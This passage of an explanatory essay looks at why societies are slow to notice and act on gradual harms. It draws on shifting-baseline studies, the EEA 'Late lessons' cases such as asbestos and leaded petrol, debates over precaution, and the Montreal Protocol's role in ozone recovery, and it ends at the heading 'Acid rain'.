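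This count gives a small, weak study as much weight as a large one, and researchers who found no difference between generations may not have published their results. Most of the measures came from farmers and fishers. No study in the review followed the same people over time. Older people may also remember the past as better than it was, though Soga and Gaston doubt that this matters much, because almost all the studies took place where the environment really was deteriorating.

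### Fifty years of trophy photographs

Photographs don't depend on memory. When charter boats return to Key West, Florida, the crews hang the day's largest fish on a board at the dock, and passengers pose beside them. McClenachan (2009), in *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, measured 1,275 fish in such pictures, using the board's known height for scale.

| Period | Trophy fish measured | Average length |
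|---|---|---|
| **1956–1960** | 424 | 92 cm |
| **1965–1979** | 400 | 90 cm |
| **1980–1985** | 41 | 60 cm |
| **2007** | 410 | 42 cm |

The average weight of the trophy fish fell by 88 per cent, from 19.9 kg to 2.3 kg. Part of the decline is due to bans on catching two large species, goliath grouper from 1990 and Nassau grouper from 1997, but the fish were still significantly smaller when McClenachan left out protected species. Passengers were catching smaller kinds of fish, though most kinds did not themselves get smaller, apart from sharks, whose average length fell by half. Large groupers made up a quarter of the trophies in the late 1950s, and small snappers made up about seven in ten in 2007.

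Commercial boats had fished for large groupers since at least the 1880s and had reduced the number of sharks in the 1930s and 1940s, so even the oldest photographs show a reef that fishing had already changed. Anyone who treats the reef of 1956 as its natural state is also using a shifted baseline.

Adjusted for inflation, a day's fishing cost between $40 and $48 throughout the period, and the number of passengers per trip did not fall between 1982 and 2006. McClenachan interprets this as a shifted baseline among customers, who paid about the same for much smaller fish. That is plausible, but competing boats tend to charge roughly what a trip costs to run, and many tourists may care more about a day at sea than the size of the catch.

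### Weather that stops being remarkable

People's ideas of normal weather can change within a few years. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts written in the United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the posts about weather in each county and week, and compared each week's temperature with the 1981–1990 average for the same place and time of year. Their estimates allowed for rain, cloud, humidity and the number of Twitter users.

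People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season, but this effect faded as the unusual weather recurred. After about five years of weather 3°C colder than the old average, the cold no longer prompted extra posts. The effect faded even faster for unusual heat in humid places, although that estimate is less precise. This evidence suggests that people compare today's weather with what they experienced two to eight years ago.

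If the temperature rises by *g* degrees a year and people compare it with the weather of *L* years ago, the warming they notice is

*g* × *L*.

If the climate warms by 0.02°C a year and people's expectations lag five years behind, the temperature is 0.1°C above what they expect. The gap is still 0.1°C after a century, when the climate has warmed by 2°C. What people notice therefore depends on how fast the climate is warming, not on how much it has already warmed. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to climate projections with very high emissions, they found that the average American would still find about a quarter of years cooler than expected.

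People might stop mentioning the heat because they have adapted to it, for instance by buying air conditioners. To check this, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made people's language more negative, and the effect persisted after five to ten years of exposure. The weather bothered people as much as before, even though they no longer found it surprising.

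Twitter users are not typical Americans, though, and someone can stop posting about heat and still vote for climate policy. Moore and colleagues found only preliminary evidence that recent local temperatures affect belief in climate change. They studied average temperatures, and people may be slower to get used to floods, storms and wildfires.

#### Frogs and frozen lakes

Moore and colleagues call their result a "boiling frog" effect, after the story that a frog in slowly heated water will sit still until it dies. The story is false. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that an intact frog tried to get out of the warming water at about 25°C, while a frog whose brain he had removed stayed in.

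Grace Liu and colleagues tested whether a different kind of chart would make gradual change easier to notice (*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, 2025). The idea came partly from Princeton, New Jersey, where the lake used to freeze often enough for skating and now rarely does. In experiments with 799 people, some participants saw a town's winter temperatures over the years, while others saw only whether its lake had frozen each winter. The trend was equally strong in both charts.

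Those who saw the lake chart thought climate change had affected the town more than those who saw temperatures did. The difference was 0.40 standard deviations, so the average person in the lake group gave a higher rating than about two thirds of the temperature group. Liu and her colleagues report in *Informing the Boiling Frog* that the lake group even believed the temperature had risen more, although they had not seen any temperatures.

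Suppose a lake freezes whenever the winter average is below 0°C, and winters typically vary by about a degree either way. If the long-term average rises from −1°C to +1°C, the lake goes from freezing in about five winters out of six to about one in six. The yearly ups and downs partly hide that rise on a temperature chart, but a chart of whether the lake froze each winter changes from mostly "yes" to mostly "no", and the break is easy to see.

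The break is an illusion, since the climate changed gradually. In a follow-up with 398 people, those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to report a sudden shift and agreed more closely on when it happened. The chart is accurate, but it works partly by giving people a slightly wrong idea of how the change took place. Liu and colleagues did not test whether seeing such charts changes what people do.

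### Creeping crises

Public attention can also lag behind a threat that experts understand well. *Hiding in plain sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) defines a "creeping crisis" as a threat to something society values or depends on. Such a threat develops over time, shows early signs in smaller incidents, and receives varying amounts of attention, but authorities do not deal with it adequately. The paper's examples include climate change and the overprescription of antibiotics.

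The definition separates the growth of the threat from the growth of attention, because the two need not happen together. The media and politicians can attend to only a few problems at once, and they soon move on. A government that treats a symptom, such as an outbreak in one hospital, may reassure people while the underlying threat keeps growing. Officials may also see the problem clearly but avoid it because they have no solution or would share the blame if they got involved.

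Attention often follows a single dramatic incident, which political scientists call a focusing event. AIDS had been killing Americans for years before the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985, and Boin and colleagues date the Reagan administration's recognition of a full-blown crisis to his death. The deaths of fifteen infants had a similar effect on Britain's delayed review of antibiotic use on farms.

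The idea of a creeping crisis is somewhat circular as an explanation of delay, because inadequate action is part of its definition. It also fits antibiotic resistance better than climate change. Boin and colleagues describe a creeping crisis as one that most people have not yet recognised, but governments have held climate summits for three decades.

### Concern that people underestimate in others

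Most people say they want more action on climate change. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. They found that 69 per cent were willing to give 1 per cent of their income to fight global warming, and 89 per cent wanted stronger action from their governments. Those countries contain 92 per cent of the world's population, according to IZA's *Global Climate Change Survey*.

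The survey also asked people how many others in their country would give 1 per cent. The average guess was 43 per cent, and Our World in Data points out that people guessed too low in every country. Psychologists use the term "pluralistic ignorance" when most people hold a view but believe that most others do not.

This mistake could matter because many people contribute more when they expect others to contribute. In the stag hunt between two fishing boats, the threshold was one half, so a skipper who thinks the other is 43 per cent likely to hold back will fish hard, while one who puts the chance at 69 per cent will hold back too. Real climate policy has no such exact threshold, but where people's choices depend on what they expect others to do, publishing the survey could change their behaviour.

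Saying yes to an interviewer does not commit anyone to paying, however. If respondents were guessing how many of their neighbours would actually pay, 43 per cent may be closer to the truth than 69. In an interview published by Eco-Business as *Why the global backing for climate action is 'underestimated'*, Andre and colleagues warn that support in the survey is not the same as support for a specific policy. A carbon tax, for example, also has to seem fair and effective.

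### How much of the delay perception explains

The way people perceive threats may help explain why they neglect slow harms, but a trait that all people share cannot explain why some governments acted decades before others. Robert Olson's *Missing the Slow Train* cites the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who argues that the human brain responds best to threats that are intentional, immoral, imminent and sudden. Slow harms usually have none of these features. Yet Sweden has taxed carbon since 1991, while the United States still has no national carbon tax.

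Decision-makers didn't depend on their own senses either. Canada's fisheries minister overruled scientists' advice on cod in 1989, and inshore fishers had felt the harm even before the government measured it.

Perception probably has more influence on when governments act and what they aim for. Ministers who have ignored a trend for years may respond within weeks to a cluster of deaths, and a society that has forgotten how many fish there used to be will settle for a modest recovery. Nobody has measured how large these effects are. Soga and Gaston say the next thing to study is how shifting baselines influence environmental policy.

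The public's short attention also helps organised opponents. A coal company follows a carbon bill from the first draft to the last vote, while most voters hear about it for a few days. A small industry can still get its way even if nine in ten people want more action, provided they seldom think about it. Normalisation adds to the delay mainly by weakening the public's side in a distributive conflict. A more striking chart would help only if it kept people's attention until the vote.

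## How long responses took: lessons drawn across environmental and health hazards

Governments have also been slow to act on hazards unrelated to fish, antibiotics or carbon dioxide. The European Environment Agency, an EU body that supplies governments with environmental data, published two collections of case studies of such hazards. The first, *Late lessons from early warnings* by Harremoës, Gee and colleagues (2001), contains fourteen, including asbestos, radiation and BSE ("mad cow disease"). The second, which has the same title (European Environment Agency, 2013), adds cases including leaded petrol and second-hand smoke, along with newer concerns such as mobile phones.

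The editors of the 2001 volume asked each author when the first credible scientific warning appeared, what regulators and others did about it, what their action or inaction cost, and what later decision-makers can learn. According to edie's news report from the time, *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the agency wanted authors to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times" and not with hindsight.

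For the 2013 volume, the agency chose topics with advice from its scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of occupational and environmental health. It looked for authors who had studied their case in depth, and some had also taken part in the disputes they described. Herbert Needleman, for example, co-wrote the chapter on leaded petrol after the industry had fiercely attacked his research on lead and children's intelligence.

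### Twelve lessons

The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, a chapter of the first volume, draws general advice from the cases. Four of the lessons are mainly about science. Researchers should allow for dangers nobody has thought of, monitor health and the environment over long periods, look for blind spots, and work across disciplines. This didn't happen with BSE. British scientists identified the disease in cattle in 1986, and the government stressed that there was no evidence of cows passing it to their calves. But research on the question began only in 1989 and eventually showed that they did.

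Five lessons are for regulators, who should check how people use a product in practice, examine its claimed benefits, compare it with alternatives, listen to workers and local residents, and consider the values of different groups. For example, doctors prescribed the synthetic hormone DES to prevent miscarriages. A trial in 1953 found that it didn't work, but they kept prescribing it for many years. It later turned out to cause a rare cancer in some daughters of the women who had taken it.

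The other three lessons are more political. Governments should keep regulators independent of the companies they regulate, remove institutional obstacles to action, and avoid "paralysis by analysis" by acting once there are reasonable grounds for concern. The last is a version of the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify failing to prevent serious harm.

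### Six hazards and their delays

| Hazard | First credible warning | First effective control | Gap | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Asbestos** | 1898: British factory inspector | 1969: stricter British dust rules; ban in 1999 | 71 years (101 to the ban) | 250,000–400,000 deaths expected in the EU over 35 years; about €400 billion |
| **Benzene** | 1897: fatal blood disease in Swedish workers | 1987: US workplace limit of 1 part per million | 90 years | 30–490 leukaemia deaths from the last decade of delay in the US |
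| **PCBs** (industrial chemicals) | 1937: liver damage in animal tests | 1972: Swedish restrictions | 35 years | No reliable total; two mass poisonings in Asia of roughly 2,000 people each |
| **Leaded petrol** | 1922: letter to the US Public Health Service | 1973: US limits on lead content | 51 years | Toxic exposure of about 68 million young American children |
| **Second-hand smoke** | 1981: lung cancer in smokers' wives | 2004: Irish workplace ban, the first national one | 23 years | About 600,000 deaths worldwide in 2004 alone |
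| **DES** | 1953: trial finds no benefit | 1971: US warning against use in pregnancy | 18 years | Cancer in about 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters |

The delay between warning and response depends heavily on which dates one chooses. Britain had asbestos rules within a year of the first proper survey of workers, in 1930, though it barely enforced them. For leaded petrol, the delay is eight years if measured from a 1965 paper on how much lead people had in their bodies. Measuring from the earliest warning that later proved right always gives the longest delay, but officials at the time could not know which of the many warnings they received would prove right.

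The costs are not comparable either. The €400 billion for asbestos is 400,000 deaths valued at €1 million each. The Nation (2000) estimated how many American children were exposed to toxic levels of lead from petrol between 1927 and 1987, which is not the same as how many were measurably injured.

### Asbestos: a century from warning to ban

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Under a microscope, the particles were jagged and glass-like. Deane explained that people could easily miss the danger because every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive, and only statistics on deaths could show what had happened to the rest. Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos* that officials ignored these reports, though nobody had refuted them.

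In 1906 the physician Montague Murray told a government inquiry about a patient who had worked for ten years in the dustiest part of an asbestos factory. The man said that ten people were working in the room when he started, and that all the others had since died at about thirty. Murray added that the disease was now less likely because factories took more trouble over dust. Nobody checked the patient's account or Murray's claim, and the inquiry did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease. The same year, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked in asbestos textiles.

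British officials looked into the risks of asbestos work in 1912 and 1917 but found too little evidence to act, because nobody had followed the workers over time. By 1918, American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. When British government inspectors finally surveyed 363 workers for a report in 1930, a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. None of those employed for less than four years had it, compared with 66 per cent of those employed for twenty years or more. The survey probably underestimated the disease, since it left out people who had become too ill to work.

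Britain introduced asbestos dust controls in 1931 but brought only two prosecutions up to 1968. The rules also covered only parts of the manufacturing process, not workers who installed asbestos insulation, many of whom were at greater risk.

Asbestos companies made it harder to learn more about the dangers. The manufacturer Turner Brothers asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study its workers, and Doll found that those with at least twenty years' exposure had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. The directors tried to suppress the result, but Doll published it in 1955. In the United States, a manufacturer refused to show its records to the physician Irving Selikoff, who used trade union records instead. He found that 339 of the 392 workers with twenty or more years of exposure had asbestosis.

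By 1964 most experts also accepted that asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. A few months of exposure can be enough, and the cancer appears about forty years later on average. Gee and Greenberg call the problem this creates the "latency lacuna". If factories halve their dust every twenty years and the disease takes forty years to appear, a study of today's patients measures the effect of dust four times as thick as today's workers breathe. The manufacturer can truthfully say that conditions have improved, but it takes another forty years to show whether they have improved enough, and by then the manufacturer can say the same about newer conditions.

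Television documentaries in the 1970s and 1980s helped bring about tighter controls on asbestos, and Britain banned it in 1999. *Mineral Dusts are Dangerous* (Slavin, 2006) cites an estimate of about 90,000 British deaths from mesothelioma between 1968 and 2050. According to a study for Greenpeace, a Dutch asbestos ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have prevented about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 cases of disease.

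Asbestos slowed fires and made brakes safer, and in 1967 *The Lancet* argued that it could save more lives than it endangered. But many American oil refineries had been using mineral wool for insulation since the 1940s, and substitutes existed for most other uses by the 1970s.

### Leaded petrol: research that nobody continued

In the early 1920s, General Motors wanted a fuel additive to stop engines from knocking. In 1921, its chemist Thomas Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in a car running on a blend with 30 per cent alcohol and praised the fuel. The company instead chose tetraethyl lead, which was likely to be much more profitable.

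The chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would linger in busy streets. When the surgeon general asked General Motors, Midgley said he was confident that the average street would be practically free of lead, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to run animal tests. Ethyl, which General Motors had set up with DuPont and Standard Oil to make the lead additive, had the right to approve the bureau's draft reports.

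In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning within days. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines published its finding that the public was not at risk. Several leading medical scientists objected that the tests were too short and used too few animals.

In May 1925 the surgeon general called a conference on leaded petrol that lasted less than seven hours. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that the fuel would be in use almost everywhere before the public noticed. Several doctors wanted the industry to prove that it was safe. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died.

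Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists studied 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers for seven months. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might still cause disease and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". The Public Health Service never continued it. Needleman and Gee write in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that Ethyl and General Motors funded and conducted all studies of the additive for the next forty years.

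Robert Kehoe, the industry's leading scientist, relied on comparison groups that had also been exposed to lead. He compared workers who handled the additive with other men at the same factory, found lead in both groups, and concluded that lead was natural and could not be very harmful. When he later found lead in farmers outside Mexico City, he took this as confirmation. If exposed workers carry 30 units of lead and the supposedly unexposed carry 20, comparing them measures the effect of only the extra 10 units and misses the harm from the first 20.

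In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that the lead levels considered normal were far above natural levels. Patterson and colleagues had used ice cores and ancient remains to trace the rise in lead, and concluded that modern people carried about 600 times as much as their pre-industrial ancestors. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper for the journal, recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. After Patterson refused research money from Ethyl, the Public Health Service did not renew a long-standing contract with him.

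General Motors, which had introduced leaded petrol, sold Ethyl in 1962. In 1970 it announced that it would fit new cars with catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases but stop working if the fuel contains lead, so it now needed lead-free petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency ordered cuts in the lead content of petrol in 1973. Lead producers sued, and in 1976 an appeal court ruled that the agency could act before harm was certain. The average American child's blood lead fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 3.2 in 1991.

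In Britain, the main obstacle was disagreement between ministries. In 1981 the health and environment ministries wanted lead-free petrol, but the transport and energy ministries and the Treasury defeated them. Britain also had Europe's largest factory for lead additives. In 1983, after a well-funded public campaign and with an election approaching, the government accepted a royal commission's recommendation to introduce lead-free petrol within half an hour of the report's publication. Germany had limited lead in 1972 and again in 1976, with no noticeable cost to its economy. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

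### Harm from companies and harm to a commons

Most of the hazards in the table were not commons problems. A limited number of companies made asbestos products, PCBs and DES, and mainly harmed their workers, customers and neighbours. Leaded petrol is a mixed case because millions of drivers polluted air that everyone shared, but one company dominated the supply of the additive and drivers had little choice of fuel.

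A government can stop a company from selling a poison without waiting for other countries or a million users to agree. These cases should have been easier than climate change, yet they still took decades. This shows that long delays can occur without free riding, and that a few firms with a lot to lose can be enough to cause them. Harremoës and colleagues likewise suspect that a lack of political will mattered even more than a lack of trusted information.

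Competition can make responsible companies worse off. The pottery manufacturer Josiah Wedgwood wanted the British government to extend the Factories Act of 1833 to potteries, so that less scrupulous rivals would face the same costs of protecting workers from lead. Other manufacturers opposed this, and the controls came only in 1867.

The comparison has limits because asbestos victims could sue a company, while people whose homes flood as the climate warms can't easily show whose emissions were responsible. The asbestos producer Johns Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 to deal with the claims against it. For much of their history, asbestos and lead also lacked the public measurements that define a foreseen commons harm. The advice to pay for long-term monitoring would have helped asbestos workers in 1906 more than it helps with the climate today, because scientists already measure the climate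 in great detail.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Nearly all the cases in the two volumes are false negatives, hazards that governments should have regulated earlier. A false positive is a hazard that a government regulated on early evidence but that later turned out not to need regulation. The agency invited industry to suggest false positives for the first volume but received none that it considered suitable.

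*The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases that critics had called over-regulation. They compared each case with assessments by international scientific bodies or, where none existed, with national reviews and journal articles. They counted a case as a false positive only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the suspected risk did not exist.

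| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Real risk** | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| **"The jury is still out"** | 32 | Mobile phones |
| **Alarm without regulation** | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| **Critics looked at only part of the risk** | 7 | Nuclear power |
| **One risk traded for another** | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| **False positive** | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

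The other false positives were warning labels for the sweetener saccharin, American restrictions on irradiated food, and extra planting of maize in 1971 because officials expected another severe outbreak of a crop disease.

Swine flu shows that acting on a false positive can still be reasonable. After the virus infected twelve soldiers and one died, President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. Some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, and several died. But the flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented similar losses, even a 3.5 per cent chance of a pandemic justified spending $135 million, leaving aside the side effects. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was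 clearer, which would have avoided most of the harm.

Hansen and Tickner's count of false positives can't support their broad conclusion that fear of them is "misplaced". They examined only cases that critics had complained about, so the count doesn't measure how often precautionary rules in general are mistaken. In the largest group, 32 cases, whether the risk was real is still unsettled. If regulators had acted in all 32 and half of the risks later proved unfounded, there would be 20 false positives instead of four. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

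### The case against precaution

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that societies become safer mainly by trying new things and correcting their mistakes, and that blocking a technology until someone proves it safe also blocks what people would have learned from it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the precautionary principle gives no direction because regulation also creates risks, so a strict version would forbid both the hazard and the remedy.

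One of the agency's cases supports Sunstein. When oil companies removed lead from petrol, they often replaced it with MTBE, a chemical that leaked from storage tanks and gave groundwater an unpleasant taste and smell. Wildavsky is less persuasive on particular risks. He counted acid rain and global warming among his examples of exaggerated alarms, but Hansen and Tickner class both as real.

The Scientific Alliance, a British group sceptical of environmental regulation, reviewed the 2013 volume for Cambridge Network and called it "highly political". The group quoted the preface, which condemns inequality and the "adulation of wealth", and objected that the volume defined a false positive too narrowly. The criticism of the preface's tone is fair. But the group was wrong to say that the volume treated the danger of the MMR vaccine as unresolved. Hansen and Tickner listed MMR among the alarms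 that had not led to regulation, and reported that large studies had found no link with autism. Their definition of a false positive still leaves out a real harm, since fewer British parents had their children vaccinated even though no government had restricted the vaccine.

The agency's selection of cases is a more serious problem. Suppose officials receive 1,000 equally credible warnings, of which 50 are correct. A historian who studies only those 50 will find that officials should have acted every time, but officials who acted on all 1,000 would have been wrong 950 times. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on the costs. If a missed hazard costs 100 and a precaution costs 1, acting on every warning costs 1,000 and prevents damage of 5,000. If each precaution costs 10, the total cost is 10,000 and the policy does more harm than good. In general, a precaution is worthwhile if

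*p* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability that the warning is correct, *H* is the harm the precaution would prevent and *C* is its cost. The agency's histories give a good idea of *H*, but they say almost nothing about *p*.

### What later evidence has done to the lessons

Some of the unresolved cases have become clearer since 2013, but the evidence of harm has not strengthened in all of them. A 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, so the chapter that treated phones as a possible cause now appears to overstate the risk. But in 2023 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed PFOA, a chemical long used to make Teflon, as carcinogenic to humans. That year the EU's food safety agency also cut its safe intake for bisphenol A, once used in baby bottles, by a factor of 20,000, though Germany's risk assessment institute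 thought the cut was far too large.

The advice to act on "reasonable grounds for concern" has proved hard to apply. In *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle in European Union*, Garnett and Parsons (2017) examined 15 EU laws and legal decisions and found no clear standard for how much evidence justified precaution. Lawmakers did not consistently follow the European Commission's guidance. Courts were more consistent and required plausible evidence of a hazard. Garnett and Parsons also cite a comparison of 100 risks by Wiener and colleagues, in which neither Europe nor the United States was consistently more cautious.

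The advice on research is sounder because it does not depend on guessing which warnings are correct. A survey of asbestos workers in 1906 would have been useful whatever it found, as would a long-term study of lead after 1926. But studies must be independent of the companies that sell the product, and governments have to decide what to do in the meantime. Ethyl had little reason to want to know whether leaded petrol was safe, because it could sell it for decades without proving that it was.

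## Where early warnings were acted on, and the claim that slow disasters get averted

Two of the fourteen cases in the European Environment Agency's first volume ended much better than asbestos. Thirteen years after the first warning, governments agreed to limit the chemicals that destroy ozone. Rich countries have since removed most of the sulphur pollution that causes acid rain. Some writers think people usually deal with slow dangers like these once they have seen them.

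Scott Adams, the cartoonist who drew *Dilbert*, turned this into a "Law of Slow Moving Disasters". He wrote that whenever humanity can see such a disaster coming, "we find a way to avoid it". Thomas Malthus expected population to outgrow the food supply, but farming improved. People also expected a nuclear war, the end of oil and ruin from the American national debt, and none of these had happened. FreedomWorks' *The Future?*, a page from an American free-market group, quotes Adams applying the law to global warming, on the grounds that no climate model can predict human resourcefulness.

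The Swedish philosopher Stefan Schubert makes a weaker claim in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), which is that forecasters tend to underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster, as if everyone would sleepwalk into it. Marx, for example, did not expect the ruling classes to do enough to prevent a revolution. One cause of the bias is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. Another is that forecasters confuse predictions with warnings, which describe what will happen if nobody acts. Schubert adds that a flat prediction of disaster may move people to act more than a conditional warning would, and so make the disaster less likely.

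Readers of Schubert's essay objected to most of Adams's examples. The Cold War ended because the Soviet Union fell apart, which surprised nearly everyone. The American deficit was shrinking when Adams wrote, but even a small deficit adds to the debt, which has since more than doubled. Malthus described what would happen if population grew without limit, and it hasn't. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* points out that the world can already grow enough food for 10.5 billion people, about where population should peak later this century. Farmers who bought better seed were trying to earn more, not heeding Malthus's warning.

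Tobacco is a counterexample to the claim that slow disasters get averted. Researchers had shown by the 1950s that smoking causes lung cancer, and it still kills more than seven million people a year. Climate change, the overfishing of cod and antibiotic resistance are counterexamples too. One reader listed the First World War, the sinking of the *Titanic* and the financial crisis of 2008 as disasters that people had time to avert but didn't. The war took weeks to develop and the sinking took hours, so neither refutes a claim about slow disasters.

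These objections don't refute Schubert's claim, because it allows for many cases in which societies sleepwalk into disaster. He expects this when a disaster comes too fast, is hard to see, matters less to voters than their immediate concerns, involves conflict or free riding, or proves technically harder to prevent than people thought. He cites climate change under two of these conditions. The Wilson Center's report on slow threats is more pessimistic, arguing that such problems "seldom galvanize people to action" even when people notice them. The response to ozone depletion is the best-known case against that view.

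### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone in the stratosphere, where it absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. CFCs are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light then breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom destroys many thousands of ozone molecules, because it comes free again after each reaction. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss when Molina and Rowland published their warning.

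American shoppers began to avoid aerosol sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most of them. Replacing CFCs in sprays was easy because pumps and other propellants worked just as well, but it was harder in refrigeration. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, and the industry organised against further rules.

In May 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third. DuPont supported international limits the following year. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the ozone loss. Once they had, governments tightened the treaty twice, requiring industrialised countries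 to stop making CFCs by 1996.

DuPont had several reasons to change sides. CFCs brought in only a small part of its revenue, and it could expect to sell the more expensive substitutes. American producers, who had already lost the spray-can market at home while their European rivals still had theirs, preferred a rule that applied to everyone, as Josiah Wedgwood had in the potteries.

#### Why the United States gained by acting alone

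The Environmental Protection Agency estimated what controls on CFCs would be worth to the United States. Scott Barrett and Cass Sunstein both later used its figures, which are in 1985 dollars.

| | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US acts alone** | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | $1,352 billion |
| **Other countries act too** | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | $3,554 billion |

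Most of the benefit was skin cancer deaths avoided, many of them far in the future, so the total depends on the discount rate. But the United States could gain $65 for every $1 it spent on cutting CFCs, so it would still have gained by acting alone if the benefit had been 98 per cent smaller. It was therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, unlike the countries in the simplified climate treaty described earlier, where a country that cut its emissions alone spent 5 to gain 2.

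Other countries had less reason to act. Dark skin protects better against ultraviolet light, and China and India expected to need many cheap refrigerators. A small country acting alone would also have had little effect on the ozone layer.

#### How the treaty made staying out expensive

The Montreal Protocol took effect only when at least eleven countries had ratified it and together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it covered. Members then had to stop buying CFCs from non-members. Later they also had to stop selling CFCs to non-members and importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. With these rules in place, a non-member could no longer gain by taking over production that members had given up.

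Barrett's treaty example can show why the minimum membership matters. A country that joins loses 3 by cutting its emissions. Now suppose that members and outsiders don't trade with each other, and that a country loses 0.1 for each country it can't trade with. If 50 of the other 99 countries have joined, a newcomer loses 7.9 by joining (3 from cutting emissions and 4.9 from lost trade with outsiders) but only 5 by staying out. If 80 have joined, it loses 4.9 by joining and 8 by staying out. Once there are 65 members, every remaining country wants to join.

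South Korea joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992, largely because it feared for its exports. Poor countries got an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that paid for their switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The treaty's Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for the fund's next three years, more than half of it in new contributions. It also reports that 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out so far.

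#### Recovery so far

Ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to the World Meteorological Organization's release *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. These dates come from a 2022 assessment and may change with the next full report, which is due at the end of this year according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

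The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to whether the ozone layer is recovering. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, and the missing ozone peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010 (WMO bulletin, September 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of measurements, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres. NOAA (2026), the American ocean and weather agency, attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica. If the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000, the hole would have been roughly 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger.

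The treaty also has a gap, because it exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Negotiators allowed this because they assumed that only 0.5 per cent would leak and that this use would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical leak at 3.6 per cent. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), citing the same study, reports that the use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. The leaks are therefore about nineteen times as large as they would be at the assumed rate and the 2000 level of use. Reimann and colleagues expect that, without new controls, the ozone layer outside the polar regions will recover about seven years late.

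Rockets are a newer problem for the ozone layer. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* estimates that ambitious growth in launches would reduce ozone across most of the world by 0.29 per cent, about as much as the layer has been regaining per decade. With slower growth in launches, the estimated loss is 0.17 per cent, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Governments can respond to such problems only if somebody measures the air. In 2018, researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although hardly any country admitted to producing it. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after a crackdown there. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* calculates that the ozone hole would have recovered about two years later if the secret production had taken ten years to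 end and most of it had gone into foam, which leaks slowly. But the monitoring network is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026), and the treaty's members failed in November to agree on new stations.

### Acid rain

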